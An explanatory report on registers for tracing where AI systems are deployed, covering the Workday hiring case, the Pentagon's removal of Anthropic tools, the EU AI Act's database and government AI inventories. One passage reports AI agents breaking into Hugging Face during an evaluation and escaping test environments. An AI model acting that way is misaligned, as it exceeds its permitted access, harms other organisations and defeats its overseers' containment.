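# Tracking where AI systems are deployed: registers for tracing incidents and assigning responsibility

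## What is the difference between selling an AI system and deploying it?

An AI system is software that produces predictions, rankings, text or decisions from data, usually by machine learning. Companies sell such systems to employers, hospitals, banks and government agencies. The sellers' product pages, customer counts and accounts show that a product exists and that people pay for it, but not which organisation is running which version, for what purpose and on whom. A job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejected needs that information, as does a manufacturer that wants to warn everyone running a faulty version.

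Governments keep registers of other risky products, which are central lists with a fixed form of entry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives several American examples. The Food and Drug Administration lists food facilities, drugs and medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material. Anyone designing a register for AI must first decide what each entry should represent.

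A *provider* is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. A *deployment* is one organisation's use of one AI system for one purpose, so a bank that runs the same chatbot for customers and for staff has two deployments. A *product register* lists the systems or models on offer, with at most one entry per product. A *deployment register* has one entry, called a *deployment record*, for each deployment. If 400 hospitals each use the same triage tool for one purpose, the tool has one entry in a product register and 400 in a deployment register.

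Provider and deployer are roles, and one company can hold both. Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban’s fallout* (2026) describes Labrynth, a firm that makes AI tools for permits and compliance paperwork. Labrynth built its products on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and its engineers also used Claude to write code. Labrynth was a deployer when its engineers coded with Claude and a provider when it sold its permit software. The customers who bought that software were also deployers, using a product built on another company's model.

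### From licence to retirement

An AI system goes through several stages between the signing of a contract and the day an organisation stops using it, and different people can observe each stage.

| Stage | What has happened | Who can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | The customer has acquired the right to use the system | Provider and customer, from the contract |
| Installed | The customer's staff have connected it to their computers and data | The customer; the provider too, if it hosts the software |
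| Switched on | An administrator has enabled the AI function | The same |
| Used on real cases | People act on its output | The deployer, if it keeps logs |
| Changed | Someone has replaced the model, altered the settings or extended the purpose | Whoever made the change |
| Retired | The deployer has stopped using it | The deployer |

A lawsuit over hiring software shows how selling an AI system can differ from deploying it. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. According to HR Dive, the suit alleges that Workday's AI recommendations harmed applicants aged 40 and over. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that any employer that buys Workday Recruiting gets access to Candidate Skills Match, an algorithmic feature that estimates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. The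 purchase does not establish that the employer wanted the feature or looked at its results.

In July 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, ordered Workday to list the customers that had *enabled* certain AI features, a narrower group than those that had bought the software. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports that Workday could leave out a customer that had enabled the features if it could "determine definitively" that the customer never received scores or rankings from them. A feature can be enabled but unused, and under this order Workday had to prove that it was unused before omitting the customer.

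Workday's product also changed while employers were using it. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024 and could then offer its customers additional AI features, so an employer with an old contract could end up with new AI. Labrynth replaced the underlying model, switching from Claude to Google's Gemini as the core of its customer-facing products. A record that named only the product and the customer would not show such a swap.

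US federal agencies have official definitions for some of these stages because they must publish yearly inventories of their AI under rules set by the White House budget office (OMB). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) classifies each use as pre-deployment (in development or acquisition), in a limited pilot, deployed, or retired. It counts a use as deployed when an agency has "actively authorized or utilized" it, so an authorized system counts even if no one has used it yet. FedScoop notes that the government's published total for 2025, about 3,600 uses, includes all four statuses, so it is not a count of systems in operation. Retired systems can also be harder to trace, because an agency must report a discontinued use in one further inventory and may then drop it. A person who learns three years later that an agency had used such a system on their claim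 would have to find an old inventory.

### Use without a sale

Sales figures overstate AI use where licences go unused, but they also leave out a good deal of AI that organisations use even though nobody sold it to them.

Organisations build some of the AI systems they use themselves. OMB's rules cover these systems, because agencies must list a use whether they built or bought the system, and whether it stands alone or is part of another application. Open models are harder to track because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run on private machines without a contract or invoice. A count of downloads would not show which downloaders used the model, or for what.

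Some employees open their own accounts for AI tools. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who has access to the military's own AI platform but pays privately for Claude. The official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home yields as much work as four hours on government systems. Anthropic made a sale in this case, but its books would show a private subscriber and no government user. Security specialists call the unapproved use of such tools "shadow AI". It featured in 20% of data breaches, according to 2025 IBM figures reported by VentureBeat, but that share is little guide to how many employees rely on it.

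The largest group may be AI built into ordinary software. OMB has given up on counting each use, calling individual reports on every off-the-shelf product "impracticable". It instead lists twenty common uses, including drafting documents, sorting email and generating code. An agency may declare each of these once, no matter how many of its offices have it. This is reasonable for a word processor's writing aid, but if one vendor's code generator turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the declarations would not show which offices run it.

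### Tracing in two directions

A deployment register is used for two kinds of tracing. *Backward tracing* starts from an incident (an event in which the use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does) and leads to the deployment, version and provider involved. *Forward tracing* starts from a known defect and leads to every deployment that has it.

Backward tracing serves investigation and compensation. An injured person has to know whom to complain to or sue, and an investigator has to know what was running. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on how to investigate failures of AI systems that act with some independence, asks for the exact model and system version, which investigators need to reconstruct an incident and can use to group incidents that the same system caused. It also asks developers and deployers to keep logs of changes with each new version. The product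 name alone is of little use if the provider has updated the product since the incident.

Forward tracing helps institutions warn people about a faulty system and withdraw it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists the ability to notify those affected and to alter or withdraw systems after a failure among the capacities institutions need. Both require a record of where the system is deployed and whom to contact. In a serious case, an investigator traces one injury back to a faulty version, then traces that version forward to everyone else who is running it.

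The Workday case shows how backward tracing works without a register. A rejected applicant knows the employer's name but usually nothing about the software's settings. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), issued in August, set out a procedure for finding the missing information. Applicants would first list on a form every employer to which they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. An outside administrator would compare those names with a confidential list from Workday of employers that had enabled the AI features, and with a second list of common misspellings of the employers' names. Applicants with a match could join the suit. The parties would then go to the employers to find out whether the software had withheld a recommendation from each applicant.

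The arrangement was elaborate because the court accepted that publishing even Workday's general customer list might harm the company. Applicants therefore had to type in employers' names from memory instead of ticking boxes. The court also said that Workday's list would not be "controlling", and that a dispute over whether a customer had enabled a feature would go to the judge. The list was of limited use to an investigator, since the ruling required employers' names but did not mention software versions. Still, Workday could at least compile one, while a provider whose model runs inside other companies' products may have no such list to hand over.

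When the US Department of Defense tried to remove Anthropic's products in 2026, it had to find every place where they ran and take them out, as it would have if they had a dangerous fault. The dispute was over contract terms, not a defect. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being allowed to use them for "all lawful purposes". In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

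A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI technology. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work. A second memo in April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Air Force issued its own order only on 21 May. On 9 July, more than four months after the ban, the Air Force Research Laboratory was still trying to find out where the products were. It asked its contractors to look for them anywhere in their systems, report what they found through an online form by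 1 August, and remove it by 1 September.

The contractors could not easily answer. Software companies subcontract to and partner with one another, so the user of an application may not know that it relies on Anthropic, Breaking Defense pointed out. An industry source told Nextgov/FCW, in the report that Washington Technology carried, that some firms might use Claude only to test or review code they then delivered to the government, and that they were struggling to work out how far the ban reached. A single purchasing agreement had let civilian agencies use Claude in many different ways. The Department of Health and Human Services, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the national laboratories had all piloted or integrated it under that agreement, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Someone with a copy of the agreement would have known who was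 entitled to use Claude, but would still have had to ask each agency what it had used Claude for.

By 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, was saying that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models, but Vincent's report of the remark doesn't give a count of everything that had to move. Later that month, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In early October, seven months after the order, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Seven months may be quick enough for a dispute over terms, but it would be slow if a fault in the system were injuring people. Seven weeks of that time passed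 between the Pentagon's April memo and the Air Force's own order.

### Why a list of models is not enough

Most proposals for AI registers have focused on models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers of the largest generative models confidentially disclose their models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government. Using an unregistered model would be unlawful. Customers could ask a developer for evidence of registration, but the registry would collect no information about the customers.

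McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked the idea out in detail the following year. Developers would register frontier models, the most capable ones, before releasing them, and would confirm or update each entry twice a year. The proposal mentions information on models "and their deployers", but the fields in its summary cover only the developer and the model, including parameters, computing power, training data, architecture, security, test results, functions, and how the developer monitors the model after release. None of them requires a list of the organisations using the model. The fields suit the proposal's purpose, which is to show governments what the leading developers are building. But the proposal has other shortcomings for tracking deployment. The threshold for registration would exclude every model already in use in September 2024, and a skills-matching feature in hiring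 software would probably never meet it. Developers could also keep entries current for only the most capable models in a family, so an older version still running in a thousand offices might have no current entry.

A third proposal, first made by Przemyslaw Grabowicz, Nicholas Perello and Yair Zick in 2023, comes closer. They and four more authors have since revised it, no earlier than late 2025, as *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues). They want AI registers in many countries to share one data model covering operators, products and deployments, so that people could follow a system from its source through the supply chain to those it affects. Operators and systems would get unique identifiers, as companies in finance already do. The researchers think the scheme is compatible with the EU AI Act's database of high-risk systems. However, their sample entries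 are for competing hiring systems, each with a system number and test scores for buyers to compare, and they would let each country's regulator decide how much detail to record. A shared number would let an investigator establish that employers in two countries had run the same product, but only if someone had recorded that each employer ran it.

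## Which uses of AI must be registered by law?

The EU AI Act of 2024 provides for the database that Buckley and colleagues wanted their scheme to work with. The database mainly covers *high-risk* systems that serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. Those purposes fall into eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Companies must register the high-risk systems they supply, and public bodies must also register the ones they use. A private company that buys such a system and uses it on its staff or customers does not have to register that use.

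In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. The amendments did not change Article 49, which sets out the duty to register, but they cut some of the information that providers must file and made the starting date hard to work out.

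### The five paragraphs of Article 49

Under the first paragraph, a provider must register itself and its high-risk system before putting the system on the market or into service. This applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so the database leaves out AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the database would not help a European defence ministry that wanted to remove one company's AI, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

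The second paragraph covers systems that fall within one of the eight areas but that the provider considers harmless. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the example of a system that performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself but must still register the system. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but the law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the final law keeps it. The law's preamble calls these entries "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. National authorities can ask a provider for its written reasons, but without an entry they might never learn of the provider.

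The third paragraph covers public bodies. A city council that buys high-risk software to rank job applicants must register itself, select the software in the database and register its use. A contractor acting on the council's behalf has the same duties. Under Article 26, a public body that finds the system missing from the database must not use it and must tell the provider. However, the third paragraph applies only to high-risk systems. If the provider wrongly judges that its software is not high-risk, the council may see no need to register, and the high-risk part of the database would then lack both the provider's record and the council's. Providers have had little official help with that judgement. The Commission's guidelines were due in February 2026, and IAPP reported that a draft was open for comment until 23 June.

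Article 49(4) of the EU AI Act puts certain police, migration, asylum and border-control systems in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and designated national authorities can see. A traveller wrongly flagged by one of these systems could not look up its entry. The entries also contain less information. The provider leaves out the description of the system's data and logic, and the public body gives only its own details, the details of the person filing the entry and a link to the provider's entry.

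Article 49 requires AI systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, to be listed in national registers. It does not specify what those registers must contain or who may read them, so an authority tracing a fault across borders might have to consult 27 different registers.

### What an entry contains

Annex VIII lists the information that each party must file and keep up to date. The table compares its three public forms.

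| Information | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a system judged not high-risk | Public body using a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and a reference that identifies the system | Yes | Yes | By link to the provider's entry |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | By link |
| Data used and operating logic | Yes | No | By link |
| Whether the product is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes | By link |
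| EU countries where it is available | Yes | No, since July 2026 | By link |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Yes | No | By link |
| Why it is not high-risk | Does not apply | The legal condition only, since July 2026 | Does not apply |
| Summaries of impact assessments | No | No | Yes, where the law requires an assessment |
| Dates when use began and ended | No | No | No |
| Underlying model from another company | No | No | No |

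The two cuts of July 2026 affect systems that providers judge not high-risk. The amending text on EUR-Lex deletes the summary of the provider's grounds for that judgement and the list of countries. A reader can still see which legal exception a provider has relied on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. The drafters seem to have missed a cross-reference, because Article 49 still requires the deleted list of countries in the non-public section.

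Backward tracing would work fairly well when a public body uses the system. A rejected applicant could find the council's entry and follow the link to the product and its provider. It would be harder to establish which version the council had used. Annex VIII requires providers to give an "unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable, but this need not be a version number. The annex also does not require the database to keep old entries, so someone rejected in March who looks in October may find only the October description.

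The council's form has no field for the council's own purpose in using the system. If the council used one ranking tool both to hire teachers and to choose staff for redundancy, it could perhaps file a single entry for both deployments. The impact assessment would probably show both uses, because Article 27 requires the deployer to describe the processes in which it will use the system, for how long and on whom. But the council has to publish only a summary of the assessment's findings.

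Authorities can trace a faulty product to public bodies more easily than to private employers. Suppose a provider discovers that its ranking tool undervalues foreign degrees. An authority could search for every public body linked to the product and write to each. For private employers, it would have only a list of countries and would have to ask the provider for its customers, as the judge did in the Workday case. The provider could mark the product as recalled, but public bodies have no field for confirming that they have switched it off.

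### Private companies

The drafters chose to make registration optional for private deployers, although an employer with a faulty hiring tool has little reason to volunteer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* reproduces the recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) that lets these deployers register "voluntarily". The binding text does not mention this option. Article 71, which governs the database, provides for entries only from deployers that are public bodies or act for them, as the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026) shows.

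Private use can still appear in the database when the user is also the provider. The Act's definition of *putting into service* includes supplying a system for one's own use. A bank that builds its own high-risk credit-scoring system must therefore register it, and the entry shows that the bank has such a system. If the bank buys an equivalent system, only the seller registers.

A company can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. Under Article 25, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can take on a provider's duties, including registration. The original supplier must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. This rule could bring much improvised use into the database, but many employers probably won't realise that typing a few instructions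 into a chatbot has made them AI providers.

The Act requires more information about private deployers during a trial than after it. When a provider tests an Annex III system in real-world conditions, Annex IX requires a unique EU-wide number for the test, the names and contact details of the deployers involved, and a note if the test is suspended or ended. Authorities can see these records, but the public usually cannot. An employer that joins a pilot of a hiring tool would be named in the record. Once the tool is on sale and the employer uses it on every applicant, no rule requires a record of that employer's use.

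### When the duty begins

The registration duty in Article 49 kept the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because the amending regulation postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter and Article 49 is in Section 5. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* (2026) records that the duty "formally remains applicable" from that day. Lewis Silkin gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems (those in Annex III), which is correct for most of those rules but not for Article 49.

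*Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission does not expect to have the database ready until the second half of 2027, so providers cannot yet comply. Providers also have a good argument that they do not yet have to. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in Section 1 and so does not apply to these systems until December 2027. Until then, a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk and that Article 49 therefore covers none of them. Articles 16 and 26, which repeat the registration duty for providers and public bodies, are in Section 3, which is also postponed. In practice, widespread registration will probably start around December 2027, even though the law gives an earlier date.

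Many older systems may stay unregistered for longer. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the exemption covers a type and model of system, so one early sale can exempt later sales of the same model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could be sold to new employers in 2030 without being registered, provided its design had stayed the same. Few AI products go that long without changes, so the exemption's reach depends heavily on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

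### China and the United States

China's filing rules are older than the EU's and focus on services offered to the public. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company must file within ten working days of launching such a service, giving the type of algorithm, the field of application and a self-assessment, and must update the filing when these details change. In 2023, new rules extended the filing requirement to generative AI services with the same potential influence. Each filing covers an algorithm or model in a named service, which is closer to a product than to a deployment.

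China's system, unlike the EU's forms, links apps to the models they run on. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has a separate registration route for apps that call on another company's filed model, and it tells their providers to display that model's name and filing number. Someone harmed by a public chatbot could therefore identify the underlying model. The 2023 rules do not apply to organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a factory using a model to assess its workers would not have to file anything under them.

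American rules have tended to require private deployers to publish information themselves instead of filing it with the government. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have it audited for bias and post a summary of the results on its own website. These summaries are tied to a particular employer's use of a tool, as tracing requires, but the law created no central list, so an investigator has to visit employers' websites one at a time. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 and before the legislature began revising it, required deployers to publish a statement of the types of high-risk system they used, but a type would not identify the product.

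A 2023 Connecticut law requires a yearly inventory of the AI systems used by state agencies, listing each system's name, vendor and uses. The British, Canadian and US federal governments keep similar inventories of their own AI. Again, only public organisations have to put their use of AI on a central list.

### Systems that stay with their developer

An AI company may run its most capable models internally for months before it sells them, or never sell them. The EU's database would include such a system only if the company used it for an Annex III purpose, such as choosing which of its staff to promote. Using it to write code or run experiments would not require registration.

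Two research exemptions narrow the Act's scope further. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but testing in real-world conditions is still covered.

Lawyers are arguing over how far these exemptions reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments. Some lawyers think the research exemption means the Act does not cover such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

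A company can argue that it was testing a model before release, which is what Article 2(8) describes. Regulators can reply that the agents acted on another company's live computers, which looks like real-world conditions. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data, and an accidental escape from a sealed test fits that definition poorly. Regulators may have a better argument that a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service. If staff already relied on the same system for everyday work, the company could hardly say that it was not yet in use.

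Even if the regulators won, these tests would not go in the database, because hacking exercises are not among the purposes listed in Annex III. The dispute matters for other duties, such as Article 55's requirement that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission must also publish a list of those models, but that list is a register of products and does not cover how developers use the models in-house.

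California has gone further on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. They do not have to include which teams use which version of a model, or for what purpose.

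## How complete are government registers of AI in use?

Several governments publish lists of the AI their public bodies use, which are the closest existing equivalents of a deployment register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counts Amsterdam and Helsinki among the first cities to publish one. In December 2022, the Dutch government opened a national algorithm register that both ministries and municipalities can use. Britain, the United States and Canada also have national registers, and there is now some evidence of how much is missing from these three.

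A register's *coverage* is the share of the deployments it should list that it does list. Calculating it requires the total number that should be listed, which none of the three governments has published. Auditors and researchers have instead looked for signs of missing information, such as organisations with no entries and fields that agencies left blank.

### Britain's transparency records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to describe an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records on GOV.UK. Filing was voluntary from 2021 until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments and for agencies that serve the public or regularly deal with it. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) divides the rollout into two phases,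 starting with 17 departments, including the Ministry of Defence.

Police forces and councils may file records but do not have to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request lists only two records from police forces, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from the West Midlands. The repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists nine of England's more than 300 councils.

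A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if members of the public interact with it directly. The duty starts when the tool reaches a pilot. Because the test depends on how a department uses the software, the same product can be in scope in one office and out of scope in another. The policy gives the example of software that turns handwriting into text. An archive can use it without a record, but a department that reads application forms with it may need one, because the software might misread some applicants' handwriting and hurt their chances. Using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to summarise internal government meetings is out of scope. If Copilot turned out to have a security flaw, the register would therefore not reliably show where the government runs it.

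The register has grown quickly from a small base. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. They included a tool for deciding which vehicle-testing garages to inspect and one that Camden Council uses to find tenants falling behind on rent. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports a total of 125 in 2026, and a GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, lists 155.

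The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments had caught up, publishing records for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year and giving "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services. But departments identified the tools themselves, so any tool that a department overlooked or wrongly judged out of scope would be missing from both its list and the register, and the department would still appear to have published everything. The target also excluded tools adopted after March 2025 and all agencies outside the main departments, even though some of those agencies deal with the public every day.

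The government has no central count of all the AI tools it uses. On 13 February 2026, the technology minister Ian Murray answered a parliamentary question about whether the government keeps a register of its AI systems by pointing to the transparency records (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Eleven days later, he answered another MP, who had asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. He gave no number and said there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool", according to Parallel Parliament. The transparency records cover tools that affect the public, and no central count covers the rest, so an outsider cannot check whether departments classified their tools correctly.

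The standard is a policy, not a law. Murray also said that the government enforces it by requiring teams that request money for an in-scope tool to commit to publishing a record before they receive the funds. The instructions to departments in *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) are less strict. A team has to explain its plans only if reviewers have put its request in one of the categories that get the most scrutiny, and answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. Spending checks also work poorly for AI that arrives without a new purchase, because a department that switches on an AI feature in software it already pays for may never have to make a request.

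The individual records contain more of what an investigator needs than the American or Canadian entries do. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives the example of an invented council that uses software to allocate secondary school places. The council names the team and the senior official responsible, and gives the supplier's identification number. It reports that the tool makes about 3,000 decisions a year and that the main model is version 4.1. If several companies contributed, the council should explain which one supplied which part. A regulator who received 30 complaints about the tool could compare them with the number of decisions it makes.

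The guidance recommends that teams review their records every few months, and GOV.UK keeps earlier dated versions in an archive. A parent challenging a decision from last spring could look up the record as it stood then. But if the council installed version 4.2 in March and didn't update its record until September, the archived record would give the wrong version for those six months.

### The American inventory

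The US federal inventory is far larger, at about 3,600 entries for 2025. Agencies file it with the White House budget office, OMB, and publish their own copies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies had reported individual uses, up from 21 in 2023, and that the number of entries was 69% higher than in 2024. The 11 smallest agencies together contributed only 60 entries.

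Much of this growth came from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that no major change in the agency's actual use had caused the jump (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research and development projects, after changes in the requirements and feedback on its 2024 list. If it had roughly the same projects a year earlier, its 2024 list covered about 4% of what it now reports. NASA had not necessarily broken any rule, because OMB exempts basic and applied research unless, for example, the aim is to build something for the agency's own use. Agencies have struggled to tell which projects are exempt. The Department of Energy's total rose in 2023 after a similar clarification, fell in 2024 and then more than quadrupled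 in 2025.

Some published accounts say the inventory grew by 69% from 2024 to 2025, and others say 105%. Both figures fit a 2025 total of about 3,600 entries, but growth of 69% implies about 2,130 entries in 2024, while growth of 105% implies about 1,760. The accounts probably start from different editions of the 2024 inventory, which the government released in December 2024 and enlarged a few weeks later. The number of agencies is also 41 in some accounts and 56 in others. The higher number probably includes agencies that filed a return without listing any individual use, which an agency can do by declaring only common commercial AI or by stating that it uses no AI.

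Agencies may declare twenty everyday uses of commercial AI by category, but OMB still requires a separate entry for any use that is *high-impact*, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An office that drafts newsletters with a chatbot can rely on its agency's declaration, but it would have to file an entry if it let the chatbot decide whose benefits to stop.

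This shortcut covers a lot of AI. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency could report most of that use by ticking a few boxes on a form. Some agencies have also published a list of the commercial products they use, which at least gives an investigator names to search for.

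Other AI is missing altogether. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not file entries, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Brookings adds that the inventory does not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, tried to introduce.

### Entries that are hard to follow

Listing a system in a register may be of little use if nobody can match this year's entry to last year's. OMB tells agencies to give every AI use an identifier and never to reuse it, but lets them remove the identifiers from the lists they publish. Brookings found that some agencies had no identifiers for some of their uses, and that the combined government lists for 2023 and 2024 included no identifiers.

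The researchers therefore had to match entries by agency and name, and managed this for a little over 1,000 uses, about half of the 2024 inventory. Most of the rest should have had a match too, because agencies must list a discontinued use one more time. A use that was live in 2024 should normally appear in 2025 even if it had ended. Some of the unmatched uses may have moved into the everyday categories or become exempt. Others probably just had new names, and the researchers could have matched those if each use had an identifier.

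Identifying the supplier is also difficult. The form has fields for whether the agency bought or built the system and for the name of any vendor, but Brookings reports that most 2025 entries contain no details about how the system was developed. This may be partly because OMB asks fewer questions about early projects, and nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were for systems in development or in a pilot. Even a complete form would not identify the software precisely, since it has no field for the version or for an underlying model from another company.

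The most serious gaps concern high-impact uses, which can do people the most damage. Once such a use is fully deployed, explicit instructions require the agency to answer nine further questions, including whether it tested the system beforehand, whether anyone monitors it for harm and whether people can appeal. More than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings. That figure would include uses with only one answer missing, and a blank answer does not prove that the agency lacks the safeguard. Agencies also had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and several added detail to their inventories around that date.

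Some agencies instead removed the high-impact label. In the matched sample, Brookings found 32 uses that carried the Biden administration's warning labels in 2024 but were not labeled high-impact in 2025, including nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. In more than half of such cases, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Another eight uses had no warning label in 2024 but were labeled high-impact in 2025. Across the whole inventory, agencies marked 110 uses as presumed high-impact but found on review not to be.

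Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is hard to judge whether a system is the principal basis for a decision when a human also takes part. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the process at all, which is close to the British test. The label affects what the register contains as well as which safeguards apply. If a use loses the label, the agency no longer has to answer the nine questions about it, and if the use also fits one of the everyday categories, it no longer needs its own entry.

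### What auditors found at Homeland Security

Outside reviewers have checked the Department of Homeland Security's inventory more than those of most agencies, and they have found different kinds of error. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the two cybersecurity uses in an early version of the inventory. It concluded that one was not AI and that the department did not verify whether its entries were AI. A register can therefore include systems that don't belong in it, as well as omit ones that do. In a wider review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that fifteen add required information to their inventories and check it against the official guidance.

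The department's own inspector general found more direct evidence of missing entries. Auditors compared the department's internal inventory with the public one and identified 66 uses that officials had left out without a formal justification, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports. That is a substantial number, since Brookings' figures imply that the department's 2025 inventory had about 240 entries, although the audit concerned an earlier list. OMB lets agencies withhold a use where the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. Without a written reason, nobody can tell whether officials left out a use on permitted grounds.

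In February 2026 GAO was more favourable, finding that the inventory the department had published in January contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. This is compatible with Brookings' finding about the government as a whole, because one department may do better than the rest. A completed field can also contain little information. In the department's entry for Mobile Fortify, an app immigration officers use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, the response to the question about monitoring is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no monitoring results or error rate.

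The department revised its inventory again in June. A critic quoted by FedScoop said the department had not consistently given written reasons when it downgraded a use from high-impact. The same critic said the inventory "got more honest" in the one case where a use was upgraded to high-impact, a tool called Answer Engine at the Transportation Security Administration.

### Canada's first register

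Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it and found that 44% were in development and 39% in production, so only about 160 were definitely in everyday operation. Counting all 409 as in use would overstate the number by a factor of two or more.

The 409 systems come from 42 organisations, while the Canadian government has more than 200 departments and agencies. This gap is weak evidence about the register's coverage. Some of the missing organisations may be small bodies with no AI to report, and others may have failed to look, but the register does not show which. The American rules are better on this point because they require an agency without AI to post a notice on its website, so readers can at least ask why an agency has published neither a list nor a notice.

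Canadian entries list each system's identifier, name, description, status, main users, developer, vendor and data sources, though around a quarter do not specify the data. Some describe the data only as "internal documents", which would not help someone find out whether the system had processed their file. However, the register also links systems to the government's catalogued collections of personal information. One border agency tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 of these collections, so a traveller could find out that the tool may have used their data.

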